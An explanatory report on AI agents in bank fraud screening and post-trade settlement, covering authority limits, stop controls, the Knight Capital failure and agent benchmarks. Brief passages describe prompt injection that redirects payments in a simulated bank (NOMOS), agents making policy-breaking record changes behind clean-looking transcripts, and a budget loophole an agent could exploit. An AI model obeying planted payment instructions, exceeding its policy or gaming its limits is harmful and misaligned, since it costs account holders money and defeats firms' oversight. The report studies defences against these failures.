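# Autonomous AI agents in fraud detection and trade settlement: reliability, accountability and the correction of errors

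## What the agents do and when money or securities finally change hands

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to plan its own steps and act through other systems with limited human direction. In finance, such agents have started to spot fraudulent payments and to make sure, after a trade, that both sides agree on what they owe before cash and securities move. Clerks and older programs have long shared both jobs. Some agents only collect evidence and draft a recommendation, while others have permission to hold a payment, freeze an account or prepare the instruction that moves the money.

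The cost of a mistake depends heavily on when it happens. A bank can stop a payment at almost no expense before it leaves. Once the payment is final, someone has to recover the money from whoever now holds it.

Automation in fraud detection and trade settlement is much older than language models. Most of the well-documented failures come from earlier software or from people typing the wrong figure, and they apply to agents only by analogy.

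### One suspicious transfer, screened in three ways

Suppose a customer of a British bank asks, late on a Friday evening, to send £900 to an account she added to her payees ten minutes earlier. She has never sent more than £300 to someone new.

A fixed rule is one that a person at the bank wrote in advance, such as "hold any transfer above £500 to a payee added less than a day ago". The £900 transfer meets this condition, so the system holds it. The rule treats identical transfers the same way every time, and anyone can see why a transfer was held. But a fraudster who learns of the limit can ask for two transfers of £450 instead, and the rule also delays every customer who pays a new plumber more than £500.

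A statistical fraud score replaces the condition with an estimate. Engineers train a model on past payments, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate. The model uses the amount, the time of day, the age of the payee, the phone in use and perhaps hundreds of other details to produce a number such as 0.08. If the model is well calibrated, about 8 in 100 payments with that score turn out to be fraudulent. The bank chooses a blocking threshold, the estimated probability of fraud above which the system stops a payment. If the £900 payment scores 0.08, the system holds it at a threshold of 0.05 but lets it through at 0.10.

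An AI agent instead receives a goal, such as to find out whether a payment is fraudulent and then release it, hold it or pass it to a person. It might check whether the login came from the customer's usual phone, look up what the bank knows about the receiving account, ask the customer about the payment, and compare her reply that a builder wants his deposit tonight with known scams. No one specifies these steps in advance, and a second run on the same case could take different steps and reach a different answer.

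The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, separates the technologies in much the same way. Its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes machine learning as systems that learn from data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and agents as systems that plan and carry out goals made up of several tasks. The draft lists fraud detection among banks' uses of "traditional AI", so a bank that credits AI with catching fraud may well mean a machine-learning score rather than an agent. A bank can also combine all three methods, using rules and scores to check every payment and an agent to investigate the few that they flag.

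Holding the £900 when the payee really is a builder is a false positive, meaning the bank treats a legitimate payment or customer as fraudulent. Releasing it when there is no builder is a false negative, meaning the bank lets through or fails to report a fraudulent or suspicious payment. Rules and scores also produce both errors. An agent with wide permissions can add others, such as freezing the customer's whole account when holding one transfer would have been enough.

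### From instruction to finality

Every payment starts as an instruction, a message that asks a bank to move money. Clearing then involves passing the messages along, checking them and adding up who owes what to whom. Settlement is the exchange of money, or of securities against money, that discharges the parties' obligations. Finality is the point after which the system's rules no longer allow anyone to revoke the payment or transfer. A banking app shows only a single balance, not these separate stages, and the order of events differs a good deal from one kind of transaction to another.

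When a customer pays £60 by card for a pair of shoes, the card reader sends a request through the shop's bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to approve or decline it. The issuing bank's fraud system can stop the sale at this point. Approval only sets aside £60 of the customer's money or credit, and the shop has not yet received anything. The shop can still cancel the sale. Otherwise it submits the completed sale, the network works out the net sum that each bank owes, and the banks settle, typically a business day or two later. That settlement is final, but the cardholder can dispute the purchase for some months afterwards. The issuing bank can then claim the money back through a chargeback, which is a new claim that the shop may contest. The card system therefore provides a way to correct a payment that a bank wrongly approved, but it does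 less for a customer whose payment was wrongly declined.

The £900 transfer has no such cushion. It would normally travel over Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system. The customer's bank can hold or refuse the payment until it sends it. After that, the sender can no longer revoke it, and the receiving bank accepts or rejects it within seconds, crediting the payee if it accepts. The banks pay each other later, settling the net amounts at the Bank of England several times each working day against cash they have lodged there in advance. FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant service, instead settles each transfer individually as it happens. With either service, the sending bank has only a short time to check for fraud, and every later remedy for the customer depends on the payee's bank finding the money still in the account.

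A share trade takes longer. A pension fund in New York tells its broker on Monday to buy 1,000 shares. The fund can cancel the order until it executes. Once the broker buys the shares, at $50.10 each, the fund has a binding contract, and an exchange will annul the trade only under narrow rules for obvious errors. The shares have not yet changed hands. A central counterparty now becomes, in the words of a BNY paper on the clearing of US government debt, "the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer". It nets the whole market's trades against one another and collects margin, which is cash or securities that cover the loss if a party defaults. On Tuesday the central depository transfers the shares in exchange for payment, and this is final. Traders call this timetable T+1, for trade date plus one business day. American shares have followed it since May 2024. Britain and the European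 Union still take two days and plan to switch to T+1 in October 2027.

On Monday night, the back office does reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. Suppose the fund's records show a price of $50.10 and the broker's show $50.01, a difference of $90 on the whole trade. The trade becomes an exception, a transaction that does not match or that the system cannot process automatically, so someone has to investigate. Here somebody swapped two digits, and the exchange's record shows which price is correct. If nobody investigates in time, or if the seller does not have the shares, they are not delivered on Tuesday. This is a settlement fail, a trade whose cash or securities do not arrive on the agreed day. Both sides are still bound by the trade, and they usually complete it a few days later at some cost.

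The time for such repairs is shrinking. The Block's *BNY, Citadel Securities complete Treasury repo in first use of tokenized assets* (2026) describes a purchase in which BNY, a large American custody bank, recorded a digital token representing a two-year US Treasury note on its private ledger and settled the trade within minutes instead of at T+1. The article mentions no AI agent in that deal. Settling this fast removes the night in which a clerk or an agent could have found the $90, but it also shortens the period in which one side can go bankrupt while owing the other.

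### Three kinds of agent

A fraud agent belongs to a bank or payment firm, and it scores, investigates, blocks or releases payments and accounts. It is most useful before an instant transfer leaves, though it can also investigate accounts afterwards. There is little public detail about fraud agents. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported in June 2026 that financial firms already use agentic AI to detect fraud. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes live uses of generative and agentic AI in fraud, financial crime and payments, drawing on cases submitted by techUK's members. Neither source shows how common it is for live agents to be allowed to block a payment without human supervision.

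A post-trade agent works between a trade and its settlement, matching records, resolving mismatches or preparing settlement instructions. People often have a few hours to catch its errors, and there is usually a second record to check against.

A person or company uses a customer's agent to read accounts, buy things or move money, so the agent creates the instructions that the bank's systems then have to assess. Visa announced a live pilot of this sort with the payment-software companies BILL and Billtrust. After the buyer approves an invoice, an agent logs in to the supplier's payment portal and enters the card payment, which the buyer's staff would otherwise type in themselves. Controls tie the payment to the approved invoice.

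### What is in use, and how far it acts alone

The widest count comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the 352 financial firms that answered its industry survey, 52% reported adopting agentic AI. This total includes the 29% of all respondents that were still piloting it and the 23% that said they were scaling it up or that it was transforming the firm. Young technology-based firms reported more adoption (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes the same 52% as "experimenting", which is probably fairer.

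Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves between October 2025 and January 2026, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. The sample leans towards small companies: 37% had 50 employees or fewer, and only 19 firms had more than 50,000. The result is therefore a poor guide to the few very large banks that handle much of the world's money. The survey also found that 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, but that figure covers AI of every kind, including ordinary scores. Other surveys use looser categories. One by the chipmaker Nvidia, cited in Observer's *Goldman Sachs’ Information Chief Marco Argenti Deepens A.I. Push with Anthropic* (2026), found that 42% of respondents were using or assessing agents, but a firm can assess an agent without ever switching it on. None of these percentages measures how much an agent may do before a person steps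 in, which has to be found by looking at individual deployments.

Goldman Sachs is the best-known case in trade accounting. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC on 6 February 2026 that the bank was building agents on Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic, to help account for trades and vet new clients. Anthropic's engineers had by then worked inside the bank for six months, according to OODA Loop, a news site that relayed the interview. Argenti said the work was "in the early stages" and that he expected to launch "soon", but gave no date.

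In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Argenti explained why a bank would use a language model for work that seems to be a matter of rules. Rules already handle most cases, he said, but if a bank processes hundreds of millions of transactions a day and 1% do not fit, thousands of exceptions remain. (One per cent of a hundred million is a million.) The agents are meant to handle these exceptions. They read documents, extract names and amounts, and work out whether something is missing. For instance, if an applicant and his spouse both own part of a company, the agent should notice that the spouse needs a separate identity check.

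Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, stressed to American Banker that Claude is not the system of record at Goldman. In his description, the accounting system keeps the authoritative ledger, the model extracts and compares data, and human analysts focus on exceptions and make the final decisions. He added that trade accounting has an advantage over vaguer office work, because an ordinary program can check a settlement amount the model reads from a document against the ledger.

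Argenti said that the same staff could handle five to ten times as many cases, and that rules and models together get "really close to 100%". These are Goldman's own claims, and the article gives no error rate, count of completed cases, or date when the agents began live work.

In May 2026, the London software company Duco announced that ten firms were running its agents in production. Duco sells a reconciliation platform that it says processes 20 billion transactions a month. The firms are unnamed, but A-Team Insight's *Duco Unveils Tool-Surface Architecture to Make Agents Auditable in Post-Trade* describes them as three European global banks, one broker, and a mix of asset managers and private credit funds.

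Duco keeps its agent out of the matching itself. Christian Nentwich, its chief executive, told A-Team Insight that a model given raw trade data and told to reconcile it would be very expensive to run, would leave no record of how it reached its decisions, and would start to invent things once overloaded. Duco therefore split its platform into nearly 200 functions, which an agent calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The functions that match records and apply rules remain deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and every call is logged. According to IBS Intelligence, a person must also validate consequential actions.

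Duco reports that the time needed to build a new reconciliation process fell from two days to four hours. The agent ran for about twenty minutes of that time, and people spent the rest on review. A-Team Insight describes what appears to be the same result at a single client, where the agent rebuilt a fifteen-year-old spreadsheet macro on the platform and found several errors in it that the client had not known about. Setting up a comparison of records is quite different from deciding what to do about a mismatch on a trade due to settle the next morning. Nentwich said of the effect on daily work that "the truth is we don't know yet".

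Later in 2026, BNY's pilot with Microsoft used agents at an earlier stage, to agree on the trade itself. Microsoft keeps spare cash in US government debt, and the pilot trade was for a Treasury bill, a short-term government debt security. As Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, Microsoft's treasury department told its agent which terms it would accept, and BNY set what the agents could do and whom they could deal with. The two agents then negotiated a price, and a separate layer let both sides confirm that they understood the terms in the same way. Humans approved the trade after that. PYMNTS adds that BNY's system records the messages, the control checks and the human decisions.

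Microsoft's agent here acted for a customer, and BNY's acted as a kind of dealer, not as a fraud or post-trade agent. The approval came before anyone had a contract to honour, when the trade was easiest to call off. Bloomberg called the trade a proof of concept, and one cooperative negotiation over one of the world's most easily priced securities reveals little about how the agents would behave in a falling market. PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reports that BNY also counts about 140 "digital employees" across its business, but does not explain what any of them may do unsupervised.

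JPMorgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card have tested agents that can exchange and send money without a person approving each transaction. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes a trial with two imaginary subsidiaries, one of which had to keep a minimum balance. When the balance fell too low, an agent acting for Hyundai Card compared currency quotes from several banks and instructed a second agent at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain payments business, to convert and send the money. The Kinexys agent checked the first agent's identity and authority. It then automatically executed requests within set limits and either referred larger ones to a person or rejected them.

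No real money moved. The BNY pilot involved a real trade that people approved, and the Visa pilot involves real payments on invoices the buyer has already approved. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC that the technology was not the biggest hurdle, and raised the question of who is accountable when agents execute transactions without direct human oversight. In the first half of 2027, the two companies plan to test agents that negotiate with and pay one another. JPMorgan has set no date for offering the service to customers.

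## Limiting what an agent can do and stopping it

An authority limit restricts the amount, number, counterparty or type of actions that an agent may take, and software outside the agent enforces it. A stop control, also outside the agent, halts its actions immediately. A firm has to set up both before the agent goes live, because a running agent may complete hundreds of actions before anyone checks what it is doing.

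### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

A fraud agent investigating the £900 transfer to the supposed builder could read the customer's history, hold the payment, release it, or propose a decision to an analyst. Another kind of agent, such as one that refunds customers, could also start payments. These actions carry different risks, mostly because a firm can undo some of them but not others.

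| Action | If the agent is wrong | How the firm undoes it | A limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Private data may reach the wrong person | It cannot call back data that has left | Only the accounts in the case |
| Proposing | A reviewer may accept bad advice | The reviewer rejects the proposal | As many proposals as reviewers can really read |
| Holding | A legitimate payment waits | An analyst releases it | Number of holds per hour, length of each hold |
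| Releasing | A fraudster gets the money | The firm asks the receiving bank for whatever is left | Amount per payment, total per day |
| Paying | Money goes to the wrong payee, or too much goes to the right one | The firm asks the payee or the payee's bank to return it | Amount, total per day, list of payees |

An agent's permission to hold payments should be separate from its permission to release them. An analyst can end a wrong hold with a click, but a bank can't recall a payment wrongly released over Faster Payments once a few seconds have passed. A cautious bank would therefore let a new fraud agent hold payments briefly and let only staff release them.

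The harm an action can do depends on the amount at stake and the timing, as well as the type of action. Holding a £300,000 house deposit on the day of the purchase can do more harm than releasing a doubtful £10 payment. Speed matters too, because an agent that acts quickly can repeat a mistaken freeze across 900 accounts and turn a nuisance into a crisis. So even actions that the firm can easily reverse need a cap on how often the agent may take them.

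In October 2026, the large American banks JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers' outside AI agents read account data through approved connections but did not let them move money, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

### Why a limit in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. The prompt might include a ban on payments over £500 and on any payment to a stranger. The model will often comply, but nothing forces it to. If it does not, the payment system receives a correctly completed payment instruction and carries it out.

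*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that putting an organisation's rules in the prompt reduced the number of risky cases in which agents broke them from 286 to 122 out of 300. The test withheld some of the facts that the agents needed to apply the rules, so some of the remaining violations reflect missing information rather than disobedience. A bank's agent will often lack such facts too. For example, it cannot learn from its prompt that a payee was added to a watch list an hour ago.

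*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies a simulated airline service desk where the agent has to follow a written policy on cancellations and changes. The booking software carries out any correctly formatted request, whether or not the policy allows it. In 78% of the tasks that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, failed, the booking records ended up wrong and no error message appeared, so the operator would have seen a clean transcript in which the agent sounded satisfied.

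The researchers then put fixed checks, called gates, in front of every change to the records. A gate is a short program that reads the proposed action and the current records, then allows or rejects the action. One gate checks whether the fare and the timing permit a cancellation. With four gates, the share of tasks done correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, but the researchers have not repeated that part of the test.

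Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried the same idea on payments, using a public set of simulated banking tasks. A user asks the agent for something ordinary, such as paying a bill, while an attacker has planted text in the data that tells the agent to send money elsewhere. The attack succeeded in 46.5% of the unprotected runs. With three fixed rules in place, it succeeded in none of 288 attacked runs. The most important rule allows payments only to someone the user has named or someone who already appears in the account's history.

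When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with this protection and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one task the account number appeared only in the bill, so the rule blocked a legitimate payment. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to a payee already in the account's history, which the rule permits. A payee list therefore needs to be combined with a cap on the amount.

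Fixed rules can also be wrong. One of the gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote had a precision of only 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its rejections were mistaken. Their gates also let an action through if the gate crashes. That may be acceptable in an airline experiment, but a payment should wait until the check works again. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules, and "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the lookups needed to authenticate the user. Their compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules for similar faults.

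Budgets can fail too. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that gives agents budgets of money and computing effort. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own budget by giving another agent a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version. Whoever sets a limit should test it with zero, a negative number, the wrong currency and two simultaneous requests, and should make sure the agent has no login that would let it change the limit.

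### Keeping payment details out of the model's hands

A payment can stay within every limit and still go wrong, because a language model writes a card number piece by piece, like any other text, and may get a digit wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, adds that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, for instance by converting units incorrectly.

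*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a design that keeps such details away from the model. Agents pass each request along until it reaches the right task, and ordinary program functions then carry out the task. Mastercard, where Huang works in research and development, led the work and supplied the test data.

Suppose a shopper's agent asks the system to register a new card. A conversational agent receives the request and passes it to one of two supervisor agents, one for cards and one for payments. The supervisor hands it to a routing agent, which either starts the registration or rejects the request as irrelevant. The program functions register the card, and another agent summarises the outcome for the levels above.

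The registration needs a card number, so the program pauses to request it from the user. It then runs checks on the reply, including the Luhn check, a sum over the digits that exposes any single mistyped digit. If the number fails, the work stops. Otherwise, the program stores the number in a variable, and later steps fetch it from there, so no model has to repeat it. The card and payment parts of the system can each access only their own variables and a few shared ones, such as the card's ID.

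Chua and colleagues conclude that critical information "can never be tampered or hallucinated", which is fair only as far as copying goes. A valid number from the wrong card also passes the Luhn check, and the program will then preserve the mistake unchanged. The models also still choose which task to start.

The test of the system used 1,000 short requests, 250 of each type. The table gives the percentage that each of five models handled correctly.

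| Model | Register a card | Look up cards | Check out | Reject irrelevant requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.6 | 35.2 | 39.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 74.0 | 26.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 100 |

Qwen3 did far worse at checkout than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, so a firm that switches to a newer model cannot assume that its old test results still hold. The two Llama models often failed because the request stalled before any payment task began, so no money moved.

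Success here meant starting the right task and saving or retrieving the right information. The payment functions were simulated, and no real bank authenticated anyone. The irrelevant requests were obviously irrelevant, such as asking for a joke, so the test provides little evidence about requests like "cancel yesterday's payment". The paper tests no authority limits and leaves safeguards specific to payments to future work. GPT-4.1 scored perfectly at checkout, but 250 requests are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 1.2%.

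### How much can leave before someone stops it

If an agent starts to repeat a wrong payment, a simple multiplication gives the most that it can send:

maximum loss = actions per minute × value per action × minutes until stopped

A payment firm might let an agent refund customers up to £500 at a time and up to 20 times a minute. If a fault makes the agent refund the same purchases repeatedly and an engineer stops it after 45 minutes, the firm could lose up to 20 × £500 × 45 = £450,000, even though every refund is within the cap. Lowering the cap to £250 would halve this maximum loss but would also block a genuine refund of £300. Stopping the agent in half the time would reduce the maximum loss by the same amount without blocking genuine refunds.

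Now the firm adds a cumulative cap of £25,000 a day. Software outside the agent keeps a running total and refuses any refund that would take it past the cap. At full speed the agent reaches the cap after 50 refunds, in two and a half minutes, and the loss that day stays at £25,000 even if the engineer sleeps until morning. If the cap resets at midnight and nobody has noticed, the agent can lose another £25,000 the next day. It is safer to switch the agent off when it reaches the cap and keep it off until a person has looked into the reason.

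The cap also has to be high enough to allow legitimate refunds. If the firm refunded £18,000 on its busiest day last year, a cap of £25,000 seems reasonable, provided the firm can afford to lose that much.

Keeping a running total of an agent's spending is difficult. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that rules for single transactions miss a series of valid payments that together exceed the intended limit. *AIP* (2026) proposes digital permits that agents carry and pass on, each with its own budget. The budget limits spending only under that permit, so other software has to add up the spending across permits. Without that software, ten permits for £25,000 each would allow an agent to spend £250,000.

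A limit on total spending can also fail when payments arrive at the same time. *Provable Authority*, a proposed protocol for delegating power to people and agents, gives the example of two $4,000 payments arriving together when $5,000 of a monthly allowance remains, so that either payment fits within the allowance but both together exceed it.

An agent with a $5,000 limit can overspend if it requests two $4,000 payments at about the same time. If each check reads the balance before the other payment has gone through, both pass and the agent spends $8,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this with a ledger that processes requests one at a time and reserves the money before payment, so only $1,000 is left for the second request. If a person then approves the second payment, the approval applies only to that payment and doesn't change the agent's standing limit.

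The multiplication gives the amount of money sent, some of which the firm may recover. For an agent that freezes accounts, it gives the number of customers affected. For example, 20 wrong freezes a minute for 45 minutes would leave 900 people without access to their money.

A stop control shortens only the last part of the time in the formula, because someone first has to notice the fault and feel entitled to halt a system that the business depends on. Telling the agent to stop does not count as a stop control, because the model might not comply. *Agent Contracts* (2026) makes this distinction between soft enforcement, where the prompt tells the agent how much budget remains, and hard enforcement, where the surrounding software halts it between actions. For payments, the surest place to halt an agent is the gateway that its instructions must pass through. The firm also needs a plan for instructions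 already in a queue and for payments that the agent has put on hold.

Vendors have begun to sell controls for limiting and stopping agents. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Gives Banks a New Way to Stop AI Agents From Crossing* (2026) describes a platform that puts the off switch deeper in the computer system, beneath the agent.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented failure of limits and stop controls in finance involved a conventional order router, not an AI agent. It happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

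The router, SMARS, took each customer order (the parent) and sent it to trading venues as one or more smaller orders (the children). It contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that did this counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

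In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

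At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but this information did not reach the router, SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. These resulted in more than four million executions, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

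Senior staff saw large positions build up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to an open order. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind under the load. While orders continued to go out, technicians searched for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made the problem worse because new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the router, it had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales (sales of shares it did not own) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault.

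A cap on the size of each order would probably not have helped, since the average execution was only about a hundred shares. Knight had a price cap, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 did. Other controls would have acted at several points.

| When | What happened | What would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | The technician missed a server | A check by a second technician |
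| 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 e-mails named the fault | An alert that someone had to answer before the opening |
| From 9:30 | The router sent children for completed parents | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Soon afterwards | The 33 Account passed its $2 million limit | A link from that limit to the router, which would have blocked further orders |
| During the 45 minutes | Technicians changed code on a live system | A written rule to disconnect the router first and look for the cause later |

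Knight had not connected its $2 million limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so the firm was familiar with the idea.

A second check of the servers would have been the cheapest remedy, and the SEC found that it could have prevented the incident. But that check guards against only one kind of mistake. A limit on the router's output would have worked whatever the fault inside the router. Of the lessons from this case, the output limit applies best to AI agents, because their errors are harder to predict than a missing file.

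### What the market access rule requires

Knight already had a legal duty to keep such controls. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with access to exchanges and other trading systems. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject orders once they would exceed a credit or capital threshold. These thresholds are cumulative, and the broker has to set them in advance for each customer and for itself. The controls must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

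The broker must keep these financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to the customer whose orders they limit. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still treated it as a violation.

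Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule is still in the federal code, but it covers orders for securities, and its text does not deal with payments, account freezes or settlement instructions. A bank that lets an agent handle these can use the rule's design as a model but cannot assume that complying with the rule covers them.

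*Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, lists recent failings in basic controls. Some firms set thresholds that made no sense for their business or could not show how they had chosen them. Others had no adequate procedure for raising a limit during the day or for reversing temporary increases afterwards.

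## Testing an agent before it handles real money

Authority limits cap the cost of an agent's mistakes, but the firm still has to find out how often the agent makes them. An agent that moves money is reliable only if it gets the right result, gets it again when given the same case, and keeps serious errors rare and within a known size. A 99% success rate doesn't show whether the agent is consistent, which cases it gets wrong, or how large its errors are. The remaining 1% might all be refunds in foreign currency, which a rule could send to a person, or might be spread randomly across all refunds, and an error might cost £5 or £50,000.

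### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. Another measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can generate five drafts and keep the best, but it doesn't suit payments, because a bank sends each one only once.

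If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass^k equals pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The same multiplication applies to a batch of different tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on each task, the chance that 100 independent tasks all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two batches in three contain at least one error. At 99.9% per task, the chance of an error-free batch rises to about 90%.

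This arithmetic doesn't hold when errors share a cause. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds a day, and each gets 1% of them wrong in the long run. One makes its errors at random, about ten a day and almost never more than 25. The other makes no errors except on days when a supplier changes a date format, about one day in a hundred, when it gets all 1,000 refunds wrong. Someone who watched the second agent for five days would have a 95% chance of seeing no errors.

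Copies of one agent share a model, a prompt and usually a data feed, so fifty copies are much less independent of one another than fifty clerks. An agent that checks another agent's work may repeat its mistake if both run on the same model.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no error in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

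A firm that wants to claim no more than one error in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free trials, because the upper bound on the error rate after n such trials is about 3/n. The same rule gave the 1.2% bound for Mastercard's 250 faultless checkouts. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the firm needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the live work. Running 300 old cases a hundred times each produces 30,000 results but covers only 300 situations. The results measure how consistently the agent handles those cases, but are little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

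### Counting pounds as well as errors

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices worth £2 million in total and gets ten wrong. Its error rate by number is 0.1%. If each wrong payment is £50, its error rate by value is 0.025%. If nine are £50 and the tenth is £80,000, the rate by value is about 4%. The firm should also consider how much money it could recover, since a regular supplier will probably return £80,000 while a fraudster will probably keep £800.

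*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average over a thousand tests can easily miss the catastrophic failures, and no practical number of tests will show how large the worst could be, so that figure has to come from the agent's authority limit.

The refund agent can pay out at most £500 per refund and £25,000 per day. After 3,000 trials without an error, its error rate could still be one in 1,000. At 2,000 refunds a day, that rate would produce an average of two wrong refunds a day, which would lose the firm at most £1,000. If a shared cause produces many errors at once, the daily cap limits that day's loss to £25,000. The firm can decide before launch whether it can afford both losses.

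### Sierra's simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends Sierra's tests to a fictional bank. Its τ-Banking test has 97 tasks, such as replacing a card, disputing a transaction or opening an account. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's detailed rules and for the names of 51 tools, which it cannot use until it finds them. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card, given her transaction history, require the agent to cancel it.

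A task counts as solved only if the bank's database ends in exactly the right state, however polite and plausible the conversation was. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program checks the database, and only one of the 97 tasks uses a language model as judge. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one. Annotators also read 194 of the conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to prevent success.

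The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved per attempt, first with its best search method and then with all the necessary documents already in its prompt.

| Model | Searching for the rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.52 | 32.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74 | 39.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42 | 33.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62 | 36.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72 | 33.25 |

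Search explains part of the difficulty, but even with the right pages in front of them the models failed most of the time.

The best pass^4 was 13.40%, achieved by a configuration of GPT-5.2 that solved 24.74% of the tasks on an average attempt and 13 of the 97 on all four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, its pass^4 would have been only about 0.4%. The actual figure was far higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A bank could use such an agent for the tasks it reliably solves, if the bank can identify them in advance.

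Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts and then grouped the explanations, so their percentages are rough. About 23% of failures came from inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. Around 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, the bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that follows the customer's order can file the dispute first and block the credit limit request. In another 4%, the agent believed the customer too readily. In one task, the bank's system shows a dispute as still under review, the customer claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents then credit the money. For a bank worried about fraud, this is probably the most alarming result in the study, even though it is the rarest of the four errors described.

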